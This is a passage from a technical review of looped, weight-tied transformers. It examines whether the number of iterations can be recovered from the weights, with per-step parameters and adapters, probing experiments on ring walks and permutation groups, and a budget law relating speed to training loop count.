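But this exclusion assumes that the hidden state stores only the node. If it also stores one extra bit, a block can flip the bit at every iteration and move to the next node only when it flips the bit back, so each move takes two iterations. A language model's hidden state has thousands of numbers per token, so it has plenty of room for such a bit.

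Measurement error weakens the method further. Bhat and Gopalakrishna prove that every continuous function from a cube of any dimension to itself has functions with no square root arbitrarily close to it, so exact knowledge of a function could exclude even counts in many cases. They also prove that every such function has functions with a square root arbitrarily close to it, if "close" means a small average error rather than a small error everywhere. An observer who knows the function only up to a small average error therefore can't exclude an even count.

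### The instruction can sit in the hidden state

The weights alone also don't determine what each iteration does. The clearest demonstration is in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), where Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand, without training, so that it works like a computer's processor. They compare its input to a punch card. Some columns contain a program, others serve as memory, and a few form a scratchpad for the current calculation. All of these columns are part of the hidden state that passes from one iteration to the next.

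The processor knows a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program continues at instruction c, and otherwise at the next instruction in line. With enough memory, this one instruction is sufficient to write any computer program. Each iteration of the loop executes one instruction, using nine layers:

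1. One layer copies the current instruction to the scratchpad. The scratchpad contains the address of that instruction, known as the program counter, and attention selects the column whose address matches.
2. One layer fetches the numbers at a and b, with one attention head for each.
3. Three layers subtract. They flip the bits of the first number and add 1, which makes it negative, and then add it to the second number.
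4. One layer writes the result to address b.
5. Two layers check the sign of the result and update the program counter.
6. One layer rounds all entries, because softmax never puts quite all its weight on one column and so leaves small errors.

Two short programs can run on the same weights, with 2 at address u and 7 at address v. The first subtracts u from v once and ends, so v becomes 5 at iteration 1 and nothing changes afterwards. The second keeps subtracting, with a jump back after each subtraction, until v is no longer positive. In that case v becomes 5, 3, 1 and −1 at iterations 1, 3, 5 and 7, while iterations 2, 4 and 6 only jump back. Iteration 3 is therefore idle under the first program but subtracts under the second, and the number of useful iterations is 1 for the first program and 7 for the second.

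Programs end with an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and then jumps to itself, so the hidden state stops changing. Any loop count T large enough to finish the program gives the same result.

Giannou and colleagues extend the design by replacing subtraction with a set of functions. Running their block T times executes T instructions of any program that uses those functions. Thirteen layers are enough to invert a matrix or to train a small neural network by gradient descent. The weights determine which functions a program can use, and the width of the hidden state limits the program's length and memory. Someone who studied the weights could learn the instruction set, but would still need the input to learn which instruction runs at iteration 3.

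Giannou and colleagues caution that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. However, there is some evidence of the same freedom in trained networks. Wu and colleagues could make a trained block take either one or two hops along a graph with the same frozen weights by changing only the hidden state that enters it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a layer's effect on the final output of a looped model depends on when the layer runs, not on which weights it uses.

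It is still easier to find out what an iteration does than to find out T_run. An observer who has the weights and the input can run two iterations and examine the state that enters the third, but the weights and the input don't determine T_run.

### What can restore the count

An observer who wants the count needs some information beyond the shared weights. Several kinds exist, and they concern different counts.

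| Extra information | Count it concerns | Where there is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | the default T_run, sometimes T_train | settings that developers publish with open models |
| Stopping rule | T_run for a given input | Ouro's exit gate, the stopping head of Kuo and colleagues |
| Data on which only some counts give right answers | the count at which the model works | walks on rings and other tasks with known intermediate answers |
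| Traces of the training budget | T_train | loss curves and gates in Kolokolov's models, progress per iteration in those of Zhang and colleagues |
| Per-step parameters | T_train | the iteration embeddings of Sesodia and colleagues, the adapters of Ekbote and colleagues |

A configuration file is the easiest to use, but it records what the developers wrote down, and a user can override it.

Data can narrow down the loop count if we assume that the developers run the model at a count where it works. Zhang and colleagues trained models to combine a list of permutations in order, with a known correct result at every position. For one group of models and lists of 32 permutations, accuracy was 38% with 4 iterations, 69% with 8, 97% with 16, 85% with 32 and 78% with 48. These results favor a count near 16, but the training schedule for this group set only about eight iterations for lists of that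 length, so the peak overestimates T_train by about a factor of two. Kolokolov's model that always made two passes in training also worked best with two. The peak is therefore better evidence of the count at which a model works than of the count used in training.

Progress per iteration may be a better clue to T_train, because Zhang and colleagues found that it closely follows the ratio of training length to training loop count. An observer would need to know the training length to estimate T_train this way.

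Some training objectives may leave almost no trace of the loop count in the weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a 2024 result by Gatmiry and colleagues on linear regression, where the model has to fit a linear function to example pairs of inputs and outputs in the prompt. The trained block performs one step of gradient descent per iteration and rescales each step by a matrix close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, which describes how the inputs vary together. This inverse depends on the data and not on T_train. Two blocks trained with different loop counts should therefore learn nearly the same matrix, and only the small remaining differences could reveal their loop counts.

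Per-step parameters give a much clearer record of the loop count, because developers must store one set for every iteration they train. For example, Ekbote and colleagues add a small correction to the shared weights at each iteration, so a model they trained with eight iterations contains eight sets of corrections.

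## Per-step parameters and what they record

Some models make their iterations differ without storing a separate set of parameters for each one, which leaves an observer nothing to count. Any looped model with something specific to each step computes

h(t) = f(h(t−1); θ, φ_t)

where θ stands for the shared weights and φ_t for whatever is specific to iteration t. If the file holds φ_1, φ_2 and so on as the rows of a table, the number of rows is the largest number of iterations the developers provided for. If the model calculates φ_t from the step number or from its own hidden state, there are no rows, and the file contains the loop count no more than the file of a fully tied model does.

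### Embeddings, scales and biases

The simplest per-step parameter is the iteration embedding e_t, a vector added to the previous state at step t: h(t) = f(h(t−1) + e_t). A model of width d that runs T iterations needs T × d parameters for these embeddings. The 4 × 8 model of Sesodia and colleagues has a width of 256 and runs 8 iterations, so its embeddings use 8 × 256 = 2,048 parameters, about 0.06% of its 3.22 million.

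So few numbers can still redirect a whole block. Let x_i be the vector of token i and M the product W_Q W_K^T from the attention formula. Leaving aside normalization and position encodings, the score between tokens i and j in the first layer of the block becomes

(x_i + e_t) M (x_j + e_t)^T = x_i M x_j^T + e_t M x_j^T + (two terms without x_j)

The softmax compares the scores of different tokens j for the same token i, so the terms without x_j cancel. The embedding therefore contributes only e_t M x_j^T, a bonus for token j that is the same for every token i. If two tokens have equal scores, each receives half of the attention, and a bonus of 3 for one of them raises its share to 95%. An embedding could make every position attend to the starting node of a walk at iteration 1 and to the list of edges in later iterations.

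Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, give each iteration its own normalization instead. Their RecursiveGPT models, which they trained on only 10 or 100 million words, loop a single layer 16 or 24 times. Before the attention and again before the MLP, iteration t converts the state to

n_t(x) = γ_t ⊙ x / RMS(x) + b_t

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and γ_t and b_t are a learned scale and a learned bias. Multiplying the entries of x by γ_t has the same effect as multiplying the rows of the next weight matrix by γ_t. Each iteration thus works with its own rescaled version of the shared matrices, and a scale near zero hides an entry from the layer for that iteration. The biases act much like an iteration embedding, as Gülbahar and colleagues note, but they enter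 only the input of the attention or the MLP and not the residual stream itself.

The 16-iteration model has a width of 640. Two scales and two biases come to 2,560 numbers per iteration and 40,960 in total, about 0.15% of its 27.6 million parameters. (It also has small separate scales for the queries and keys.)

Both designs are tables with one row per iteration, so the number of rows gives the exact maximum count, but this maximum is weak evidence of T_use. The largest RecursiveGPT has 24 rows, but when Gülbahar and colleagues applied the logit lens to 65,536 token positions, about half of the predictions had reached their final value by iteration 16. Another 19.1% changed for the last time at iteration 24.

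### Low-rank adapters

An iteration embedding shifts the input of a layer, and a scale stretches it. A low-rank adapter, usually called a LoRA, changes the weight matrix itself. At iteration t the model uses

W + B_t A_t

in place of the shared matrix W. A_t has r rows and B_t has r columns, and r, the rank, is small. The adapter can therefore respond to only r directions in its input, but it can do something new with each of them.

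A rank-r adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Giving each of eight iterations its own adapter adds about 3%.

Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, used such adapters to turn existing language models into looped ones. Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, has 18 layers. Their converted version has a block of nine layers that runs twice, so one shared layer has to replace both layer 1 and layer 10, another both layer 2 and layer 11, and so on. The conversion takes four steps:

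1. Average the weight matrices of the two original layers to get the shared matrix W.
2. Subtract W from each original matrix. The remainder is what the adapter for that iteration should supply.
3. Apply a truncated singular value decomposition to the remainder. This writes it as U Σ V^T, a sum of directions ordered by importance, and keeps the r most important ones. Set B_t = U_r Σ_r and A_t = V_r^T.
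4. Continue training all the weights, including the shared ones.

At rank 512, starting the adapters this way raised accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points compared with starting them at zero. The table below shows how size and accuracy change with rank. Sizes exclude token embeddings, and accuracy is averaged over seven tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. The looped models had some extra training so that they could also stop after one iteration.

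| Adapter rank | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no adapters | 0.99 | 54.0 |
| 64 | 1.07 | 54.0 |
| 128 | 1.15 | 54.6 |
| 256 | 1.30 | 55.2 |
| 512 | 1.60 | 56.2 |
| original 18 layers | 1.99 | 57.3 |

Each shared matrix has two adapters at every rank, so the count is two, but the meaning of that count changes as the rank grows. With a high enough rank, W + B_t A_t can equal any matrix, and the model is then an ordinary untied stack whose weights are stored as shared matrices plus adapters.

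### Signals that leave nothing to count

The Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues marks each step with sines and cosines of the step number. The program computes this signal from a formula that works for any step number, so the file contains no list of step signals whose length would give T.

Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, replace the step number with a position in time. Every run covers the time from 0 to 1, and the user divides it into as many steps as the computing budget allows. Each iteration receives the time at which it starts and the size of its step. The model turns each of these two numbers into 256 sines and cosines, passes them through a small network, and adds the results to get a single vector c. In every layer, a further network converts c into scales γ and gates α, which act as follows:

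x' = x + α₁ ⊙ Attn(RMSNorm(x) ⊙ (1 + γ₁)), and then x'' = x' + α₂ ⊙ MLP(RMSNorm(x') ⊙ (1 + γ₂))

RMSNorm(x) is x / RMS(x). In a run of four equal steps, the steps start at times 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In a run of eight, the third step also starts at 0.25, and it differs from the second step of the four-step run only in its size. Both runs use the same file.

The number of parameters no longer depends on the number of iterations, but it is much larger than for a table. At the width of 2,048 that Ciccone and colleagues use, the network that produces the scales and gates has 4 × 2,048², or about 16.8 million, weights in each layer, as many as the layer's four attention matrices. With three layers and the two networks for time and step size, the total is about 60 million. A table with the same scales and gates for eight fixed steps would need 8 × 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 196,608 numbers. The additional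 parameters make it possible to choose the number of steps later, so that number can't be determined from the file.

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Ouroboros*, go a step further and let the adapters depend on the text. They start from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 36 layers, keep the first eight and the last eight, and loop one layer from the middle. The adapted matrix is

W + (a/r) B diag(δ_t) A

where a/r is a constant and A and B are the same at every iteration. They come from a truncated singular value decomposition of the average difference between the 19 discarded layers and the looped one. Only δ_t changes, a list of r = 32 strengths, one for each direction in the adapter. A small network, the controller, computes these strengths from the hidden state, averaged over all tokens, and a vector for the step number. It does so for seven matrices, so each iteration uses 224 strengths, but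 the file stores none of them. The controller itself has 0.7 million parameters, and an observer who inspects it finds a rule for producing adapters rather than a list of them.

Even the step number is dispensable. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026), the model mixes the old state with the block's output o(t):

h(t) = g_t ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − g_t) ⊙ o(t)

A small network computes the gate g_t from the current state and the output of the prelude. Every iteration uses this same network, which does not receive the iteration number as input. The model's iterations still behave differently, even though its weights are fully tied.

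### Tables that mislead

A per-step table has one row for each iteration the developers allowed for, which may be more than they used. Besides its controller, Ouroboros has a separate normalization scale for each step. Jaber and Jaber put these scales at 131,000 parameters, which would be 64 rows at a width of 2,048. None of their reported runs used more than 16 iterations, so counting rows would overestimate T_train at least fourfold.

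Unused rows are often recognizable. Training never reaches them, so their gradient is always zero and they keep their starting values unless the training program applies weight decay, as many do. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.05, 100,000 training steps would shrink an unused row to about 22% of its original size. Normalization scales usually start at one, so all 2,048 numbers in an unused row of scales would be identical. An unused embedding that started out random is harder to recognize, because it still looks like a random vector, only shorter. Jaber and Jaber have published trained weights, so anyone could check how many rows changed during training.

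Random loop counts cause a milder version of the problem. If training draws the count uniformly from 1 to 6, all six rows of the table are used, but the sixth receives a gradient in only one training step out of six. The row count is the maximum of T_train rather than its typical value.

T_run can also be smaller or larger than the number of rows. A user can stop early and leave the last rows unused, but running more steps than there are rows requires a rule for the missing ones. *RD-ViT* (Renjie He, 2026) describes an image model for heart scans in which all iterations share one adapter and each applies it with its own strength. It reports that the model can run more iterations than in training without losing accuracy. If such a model looks up its strengths in a table, it must have spare rows or reuse some.

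Finally, several adapters on one shared matrix need not belong to different iterations. In *Improving Recursive Transformers with Mixture of LoRAs*, Nouriborji, Rohanian and Rohanian (2025) attach eight adapters to some of the shared MLPs in their larger models, and a small network picks two of the eight for each token. The shared layers in these models run four times, so an observer who counted one iteration per adapter would get eight instead of four. The smallest model has four adapters and runs each shared layer twice, so the count would again be double. The method can also merge the adapters into one after training, which would lower the observer's count to one without changing the number of iterations. The observer therefore has to check in the program whether the step number or something else selects the adapter before counting.

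### Comparing one step's parameters with another's

Comparing rows can also suggest what the iterations do. If two rows are identical, the block applies the same function at both iterations. If the first two rows of an eight-row table differ from the rest, and rows 3 to 8 are nearly the same, the model may be using two iterations to prepare and then repeating one operation.

But the effect of a row depends on the hidden state at that step, so the guess could be wrong in either direction. The gated model of Hegazy and colleagues has no per-step parameters, which is the extreme case of identical rows. Yet in their largest model with a five-layer block, the block's output replaces most of the state during the first two iterations, while later iterations mostly preserve the state.

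Distinct rows are also weak evidence. Only the products B_t A_t are worth comparing, because doubling every number in B_t and halving every number in A_t changes both matrices but not their product. Even the products can differ for reasons unrelated to what the model learned as a loop. For example, if a weight is 3 in layer 1 and 5 in layer 10, the averaging method of Bae and colleagues sets the shared weight to 4, and the two adapters have to supply −1 and +1. The same holds for every weight, so with two iterations the adapters start as exact opposites, and a similarity measure would show the greatest possible contrast before the looped model is trained. Learning anything about specialization would require comparing the trained adapters with their starting values.

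The size of the difference between neighboring embeddings doesn't reliably indicate its effect either. A large difference can have no effect if it lies in directions that the layer's matrices map to zero, and even a small one in the right direction can move most of the attention from one token to another.

A fairer comparison applies both rows to the same hidden state. The observer runs the model through iteration 2, continues once with row 3 and once with row 4, and measures how far the results differ. Repeating this with the state after iteration 3 shows whether the outcome depends more on the row or on the state. Unlike reading the stored parameters, this comparison requires running the model.

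### Removing and changing per-step parameters

Most of the ablations in these papers train a second model without the per-step parameters or with a different kind. This measures how useful the parameters are during training, but not what the first model uses them for, since the second model can learn to work without them.

Per-step parameters often matter little. When Gülbahar and colleagues made all 16 iterations share one set of normalization parameters, the average score on three language tests went from 46.16 to 46.06. The score on grammar rose from 70.85 to 71.38, while the scores on the properties of concepts and on predicting a missing word fell by 0.33 and 0.49 points. This comparison used one training run per version. Over three runs, the version with separate parameters averaged 45.80, so chance variation between runs can exceed the 0.10-point difference between the versions. Similarly,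 the rank-64 adapters in Gemma brought no gain over a fully tied model, although the two models also started from different shared weights.

Ciccone and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They measured perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, for models that run a three-layer block eight times. Perplexity was 10.91 without any step signal, 10.38 with a loop-index signal based on a 2024 design by Kevin Xu and Issei Sato, and 10.28 with LoopFormer's time and step size. An untied 24-layer model scored 9.49, so the loop index alone closed more than a third of the gap. Part of the gain may come from the extra networks that process the signal. LoopFormer also needed about 1.5 times as much training computation, and with equal computation its perplexity was 10.71, worse than the loop-index model's.

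Ouroboros compares strengths from the controller with strengths from a learned table that has one row per iteration. Each number is a separately trained model's loss on the training data.

| Iterations | Controller | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.082 | 6.519 |
| 4 | 5.075 | 5.246 |
| 8 | 5.080 | 5.119 |
| 16 | 5.078 | – |

Jaber and Jaber present this as an advantage for adapters that respond to the input. The largest gap supports them, because it occurs with one iteration, where there are no steps to tell apart. The result is much weaker evidence about looping, because with the controller, one iteration does as well as sixteen. An observer who recovered the number 16 would therefore have found a loop count that made no measurable difference. On twelve passages of new text, the model also had a higher loss (5.961) than the same 17 layers without the controller or the loop (5.690).

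Hegazy and colleagues compared their gate with one adapter per iteration at three model sizes. The losses were about equal in the smallest models, at 3.14, but the gate had the lower loss in the two larger sizes, 2.89 against 2.95 and 2.77 against 2.85. They trained everything from scratch, so there was no original model whose layers could be used to initialize the adapters well. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the design of Bae and colleagues, but it shows that a model can do without per-step parameters without a higher loss.

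Only one experiment changes the step signal in a finished model while keeping the number of iterations fixed. Ciccone and colleagues took a LoopFormer trained with up to eight iterations, ran it for four, and tried all 35 schedules that divide the time from 0 to 1 into four steps, each a multiple of 1/8. The weights and the amount of computation were the same each time, but the perplexity varied by about 1.4 and the average accuracy on ten tasks by about 1.3 points. For a model with twelve iterations that ran for six, the perplexity varied by nearly 3. The best schedules took large steps first and small ones at the end. The signal therefore affects what a trained block does, and knowing only that the loop ran four times is not enough to tell which of the 35 computations took place.

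None of the main experiments in these papers swaps two rows of a trained model, shuffles the rows, or replaces them all with their average. If a swap left the answers unchanged, that would be good evidence that the two iterations are interchangeable, at least on the inputs tested. A swap that ruined the answers would be harder to interpret, because the two iterations may perform different computations, or they may perform the same computation on states that have drifted apart, with each row correcting for the drift at its own step. Copying the hidden state from one iteration to another together with its row would help distinguish these explanations, because the row would then be applied to the kind of state it was trained on.

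## Progress per iteration on tasks with known intermediate answers

Ordinary text has no known intermediate answers against which to check a model's progress, so researchers train small looped models on artificial tasks in which every step has exactly one correct result. After every iteration, they search the hidden state for each result and record when it first appears. This gives the speed v, the number of task steps per iteration. If v depends on the training loop count in a regular way, an observer could measure v and infer the count.

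### Making every step necessary

A task that seems to need many steps may have a shortcut. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on chains of invented facts, similar in form to "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to solve chains of 80. They then took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from another question. Only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect, because the models were inferring the answer from the last few relations.

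Such a shortcut exists when many paths merge. For example, "the capital of the country of" leads to Paris from any street in Lyon or Marseille, so the earlier hops no longer affect the answer. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation a permutation of the 200 entities, so that no two entities map to the same one. Chains with the same relations but different starting points then never merge, and a model can't skip the early hops.

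Sesodia et al. and Zhang et al. also build their tasks from permutations. But a model may combine hops in pairs or follow a ring in the opposite direction, so researchers still have to check which route it takes.

### Which models learn to walk the ring

Sesodia and colleagues use a task in which each prompt lists the 16 edges of a ring in shuffled order. Five questions follow, each with its own start node and all with the same number of hops H. The training loss uses only the last layer's output, so it does not directly reward correct intermediate nodes. Training begins with one-hop questions, widens the range to 15 hops by step 30,000, and ends at step 100,000. A run counts as solving the task if it reaches 80% accuracy at every hop count from 1 to 15. A model that only copied earlier answers from the same prompt would score about 36%.

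The grid of models varies the block size and the number of iterations. The table shows results for the two largest effective depths at a learning rate of 0.001, with five runs per model, each from a different random seed.

| Layers × iterations | Effective depth | Runs that solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 1 (untied) | 32 | 0 of 5 |
| 16 × 2 | 32 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 × 4 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 × 8 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
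| 2 × 16 | 32 | at least 4 of 5 |
| 16 × 1 (untied) | 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 × 2 | 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 × 8 | 16 | 2 of 5 |

No model with an effective depth of 8 or less solved the task, so depth is necessary, but at equal depth the number of iterations determined whether a model solved it. Longer training would probably not have helped the untied 32-layer model, because its training loss fell by at most 0.023 over the last 70,000 steps.

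At a lower learning rate of 0.0003, the untied model solved the task in 4 of 5 runs, taking 55,000 steps on average. The 4 × 8 model again solved it in all 5, taking 45,000 steps on average. At 0.0001, each model succeeded only once. The untied model also succeeded in 2 of 5 runs at the original rate when an additional loss rewarded correct predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. The untied model can therefore represent a solution, but training finds one under fewer conditions.

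Weight tying may not be the whole explanation, because the looped models also have iteration embeddings and different starting values. The output matrices of their attention and MLP start at zero, while the untied models start from the usual random values. Without the embeddings, the 4 × 8 model still solved the task in three of four runs. Sesodia and colleagues did not test the starting values separately, but these can matter a great deal. The looped models of Kohli and colleagues behaved erratically across runs when they started from the usual random values.

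The advantage of looping also shrinks on a harder version of the task, which uses a ring of 32 nodes so that going backward is never a shorter route to the answer for questions of up to 15 hops. The three untied runs reached only one hop each, and the three looped 4 × 8 runs reached six, zero and one.

### A staircase of intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every layer and every hop to see where each node appears. Each probe reads the hidden state at the position just before the answer. The table gives the first layer where the probe's selectivity reaches 0.5 on four-hop questions, for one successful run of each kind.

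| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| untied with the additional losses, learning rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, hop 1 appears at the end of iteration 2 and the answer at the end of iteration 4, so the hops form a staircase when plotted against depth. In the untied model, only the start node appears for 25 layers, and then the rest of the walk appears over the next five. An untied model can also produce a staircase if training supervises its intermediate layers, as in the last row.

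The staircase adapts to the number of iterations. Sesodia and colleagues compared three models on eight-hop questions, using only runs that answered at least 95% correctly:

- The 2 × 16 model advances about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and finishes by iteration 12. Nothing new appears in the remaining four iterations.
- The 4 × 8 model needs about two iterations for the first hop and later makes two hops in a single iteration, so it finishes by iteration 8.
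- The 8 × 4 model makes several hops in one iteration and reaches the answer within its fourth and last.

The third run of the 2 × 16 model is an exception. It answers 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, and its answer becomes decodable by iteration 10, but hops 2 to 7 never do. It may complete several hops at once, or it may store the intermediate nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read.

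One run of the 4 × 8 model is irregular for a different reason. It passed the test for solving the task, which scores the last of the five questions in a prompt, but it got only 65% of first questions right at four hops. Its third hop never became decodable.

Even the four 4 × 8 runs that answered every four-hop question correctly differed in speed, although they had the same design and training budget. The answer appeared in iteration 4 in one run, iteration 5 in two and iteration 7 in the last, for average speeds of 1, 0.8 and 0.57 hops per iteration.

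The logit lens shows progress of one hop per iteration less often than the probes do. In one 4 × 8 run on eight-hop questions, the output head predicts the node of hop t after iteration t, with a probability that rises from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. Only one run per iteration budget behaves like this. In the others, the head never predicts an intermediate node, and with eight or four iterations the answer becomes reliable only at the end. Someone using only the lens would conclude that most of these models do nothing useful until their last iteration.

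### Does the model use the staircase?

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the nodes that the probes found. They ran six-hop questions on two prompts with the same ring but different start nodes, and copied the state from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the receiver) at the position before the answer and at the first answer digit. In two of the 4 × 8 runs, copying after iteration 2 changed every answer to the donor's. A third run gave the donor's answer in 97% of cases. In a fourth, the change to the donor's answers was complete only with copying after iteration 6, so until then the answer must also have depended on states that were not copied. The fifth run, the weak one described above, gave the donor's answer in 46% to 70% of cases, while the other four completed the walk represented in the copied state.

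This result doesn't establish what the state contains, because a copied state that still held only the donor's start node would also lead to the donor's answer. Sesodia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a donor whose ring had a different order. If the state contained only the current node, the receiver would continue from that node along its own ring and end at a node that can be predicted from the two rings. Only one run produced that node more often than chance, in 19% of cases compared with 6% by guessing. The state probably contains more than the current node, perhaps including part of the donor's ring.

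H depends on the direction of the walk, because twelve hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward. In a 2 × 16 run on twelve-hop questions, probes found all twelve forward nodes with peak selectivities from 0.92 to 0.96, while the three intermediate nodes of the backward route reached at most 0.29. This model walks forward, so its H is 12 rather than 4. Selectivity peaked after iteration 4 for the second forward node and after iteration 16 for the twelfth.

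### A frontier that moves along a list

Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 looped models, most of them on tasks that require a running result at every position. Given g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, the model must output g₁, then g₁ combined with g₂, and so on through gₙ. In the simplest case the elements are numbers and the model adds them modulo 60, so the input 50, 20, 5 should give 50, 10, 15. In other cases the elements are permutations. The group S₄ contains the 24 ways to reorder four objects, and S₅ contains the 120 ways to reorder five. A₅ contains the 60 permutations in S₅ that take an even number of swaps.

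In theory, a model could solve these tasks in several ways. Addition and S₄ have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the list's length. For any group, a model could work through the list from left to right, or it could combine neighbors into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, which takes about log₂(n) rounds for a list of length n.

Zhang and colleagues identify which method a model uses by measuring τ(n, i), the first iteration after which the output at position i of a list of length n no longer changes. If the largest τ stays constant as the lists get longer, the model uses a shortcut. If it grows like log n, the model combines results in pairs, and if it grows in proportion to n, the model works serially. They checked this measure on a model that saw element i only from iteration i onward and so had to work serially. The largest τ rose by exactly one iteration per additional element.

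On S₄ and A₅, every model that learned the task worked serially. The correct results form an unbroken run from the start of the list, and each iteration extends this run by about v positions. Zhang and colleagues call its moving end the computation frontier. A frontier predicts accuracy at every loop count. For example, a model with v = 1 should have 4 of 32 results right after 4 iterations, or 12.5%. The averages for a group of S₅ models with that speed follow this prediction closely:

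| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy (%) | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy (%) | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the frontier by replacing the hidden state at one position and iteration, letting the model finish, and recording which outputs changed. Outputs changed at later positions that the frontier had not yet reached, but not at earlier positions or at later positions it had already passed. The boundary between the affected and unaffected later positions moved at the same speed v as the frontier in the outputs.

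The models in these experiments stored results in two ways. When the researchers corrupted a finished result, it stayed wrong about 95% of the time in the S₄ models, while the best A₅ model corrected nearly all such errors. When the researchers copied the finished part of one list's computation into another's, the S₄ model kept 97% to 100% of it, while the A₅ model returned to the correct results for its own list at 99% of positions. So although most runs patched on the ring adopted the donor's walk, this doesn't establish that a looped model always continues from whatever state it receives.

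Experiments on late iterations would not have shown any of this. In a first group of 64 models on simpler tasks, every model had perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Skipping one iteration never changed a correct answer in the 50 models with enough data to test, because they had reached their answers well before the last iteration.

A similar frontier appears in addition. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained one-layer looped models that write sums from the last digit to the first and determine when to stop iterating on each digit. Later digits become readable at later iterations, roughly in proportion to their position. The same diagonal pattern appears in the probes, the model's output head and the size of hidden-state changes. Ibrahimli and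 colleagues made no interventions, so the evidence that the model depends on this order is weaker than for the group tasks. A single probe for all iterations could not find a digit's position, so they had to train a separate probe for each iteration. A probe trained at iteration 5 might therefore miss information still present at iteration 20.

### The budget law

The speed of the frontier depends on how many iterations the model had in training. Zhang and colleagues gave lists of length n a number of iterations in a fixed proportion to n and measured the resulting speeds:

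| Iterations for a list of n | Required speed n/T | Speed on S₄ | Speed on A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

A model with 16 iterations for 32 elements has to process at least two elements per iteration to finish in time. In most cases training finds a model that does just that and no more. This is the budget law:

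v ≈ n_train / T_train

Across 23 models and an eightfold range of required speeds, the measured speed was proportional to the required speed raised to the power 0.98 (95% confidence interval ±0.04). An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. Zhang and colleagues present this relationship as an empirical regularity. They have not shown that faster solutions would be equally easy to learn, so they can't conclude that training avoids them.

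The law has limits at both ends. Combining elements of A₅ is hard enough that speed stops at about 2.5 even when the schedule requires 4. Parity, where each step only flips a bit, has the opposite limit: its speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, however many iterations were available. Handling more than one bit at a time costs attention nothing extra, so going slower would not make the task simpler. In full, the law is

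v ≈ clip(n_train / T_train, v_free, v_max)

where "clip" means that any value below v_free becomes v_free and any value above v_max becomes v_max. Both limits depend on the task.

Schedules in which the number of iterations isn't proportional to list length cause a further problem, because the required speed changes with length. One schedule used about log₂(n) + 3 iterations for a list of length n, which is 5 for a list of 4 and 8 for a list of 32. The required speed therefore rises from 0.8 to 4 elements per iteration, but the S₄ models settled at about 2. At that speed a list of 32 takes 16 iterations, which explains why accuracy on such lists peaks at 16.

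### When training finds a frontier, and when it fails

Besides the budget law, Zhang and colleagues found that looped models learn the serial method because their weights are tied, not because of what the network can express in principle. A 2023 paper by Bingbin Liu and co-authors reported that ordinary transformers learn parallel methods on such tasks. Zhang's looped models kept their serial frontier even with learned position encodings, which would help them combine elements in pairs.

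Their own comparison with untied models supports this only moderately, because sharing some weights clearly helped but sharing all of them was not the best choice on either S₄ or A₅. They kept the effective depth at 12 and the number of parameters constant, and varied how many distinct sets of weights the layers used. On S₄ lists of 64, twice the training length, the fully tied model got 21% of results right and the fully untied one 15%, but partly tied models got 25% to 28%. On A₅, models with three or more sets of weights stayed at chance, about 5%, and those with one and two sets reached only 10% and 15%, respectively.

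The third finding is that no model learned S₅ with the standard training plan, though some learned A₅, which is equally hard in complexity theory. The obstacle was the size of the group. A small model needed about 500 training steps to learn to combine two elements of S₄ and about 4,000 for A₅, but had not learned to do so for S₅ after 40,000. A larger model learned to combine two elements of S₅ in 6,500 steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave larger models of this kind extended training on pairs before moving to longer lists, all ten runs learned S₅. Forcing a serial order by showing models one new element per iteration did not help. These models learned parity but failed on A₅ and S₅.

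Even with a suitable plan, success can depend on the random seed. Only 8 of 22 runs learned A₅ from scratch with n iterations per list, and the rest never got past the second position. In three sets of 16 runs that differed only in their seed, the share of a 32-element list that the frontier completed within the training budget predicted accuracy on lists of 64 and 128 elements. The rank correlations were 0.83 for S₄, 0.90 for A₅ and 0.58 for parity.

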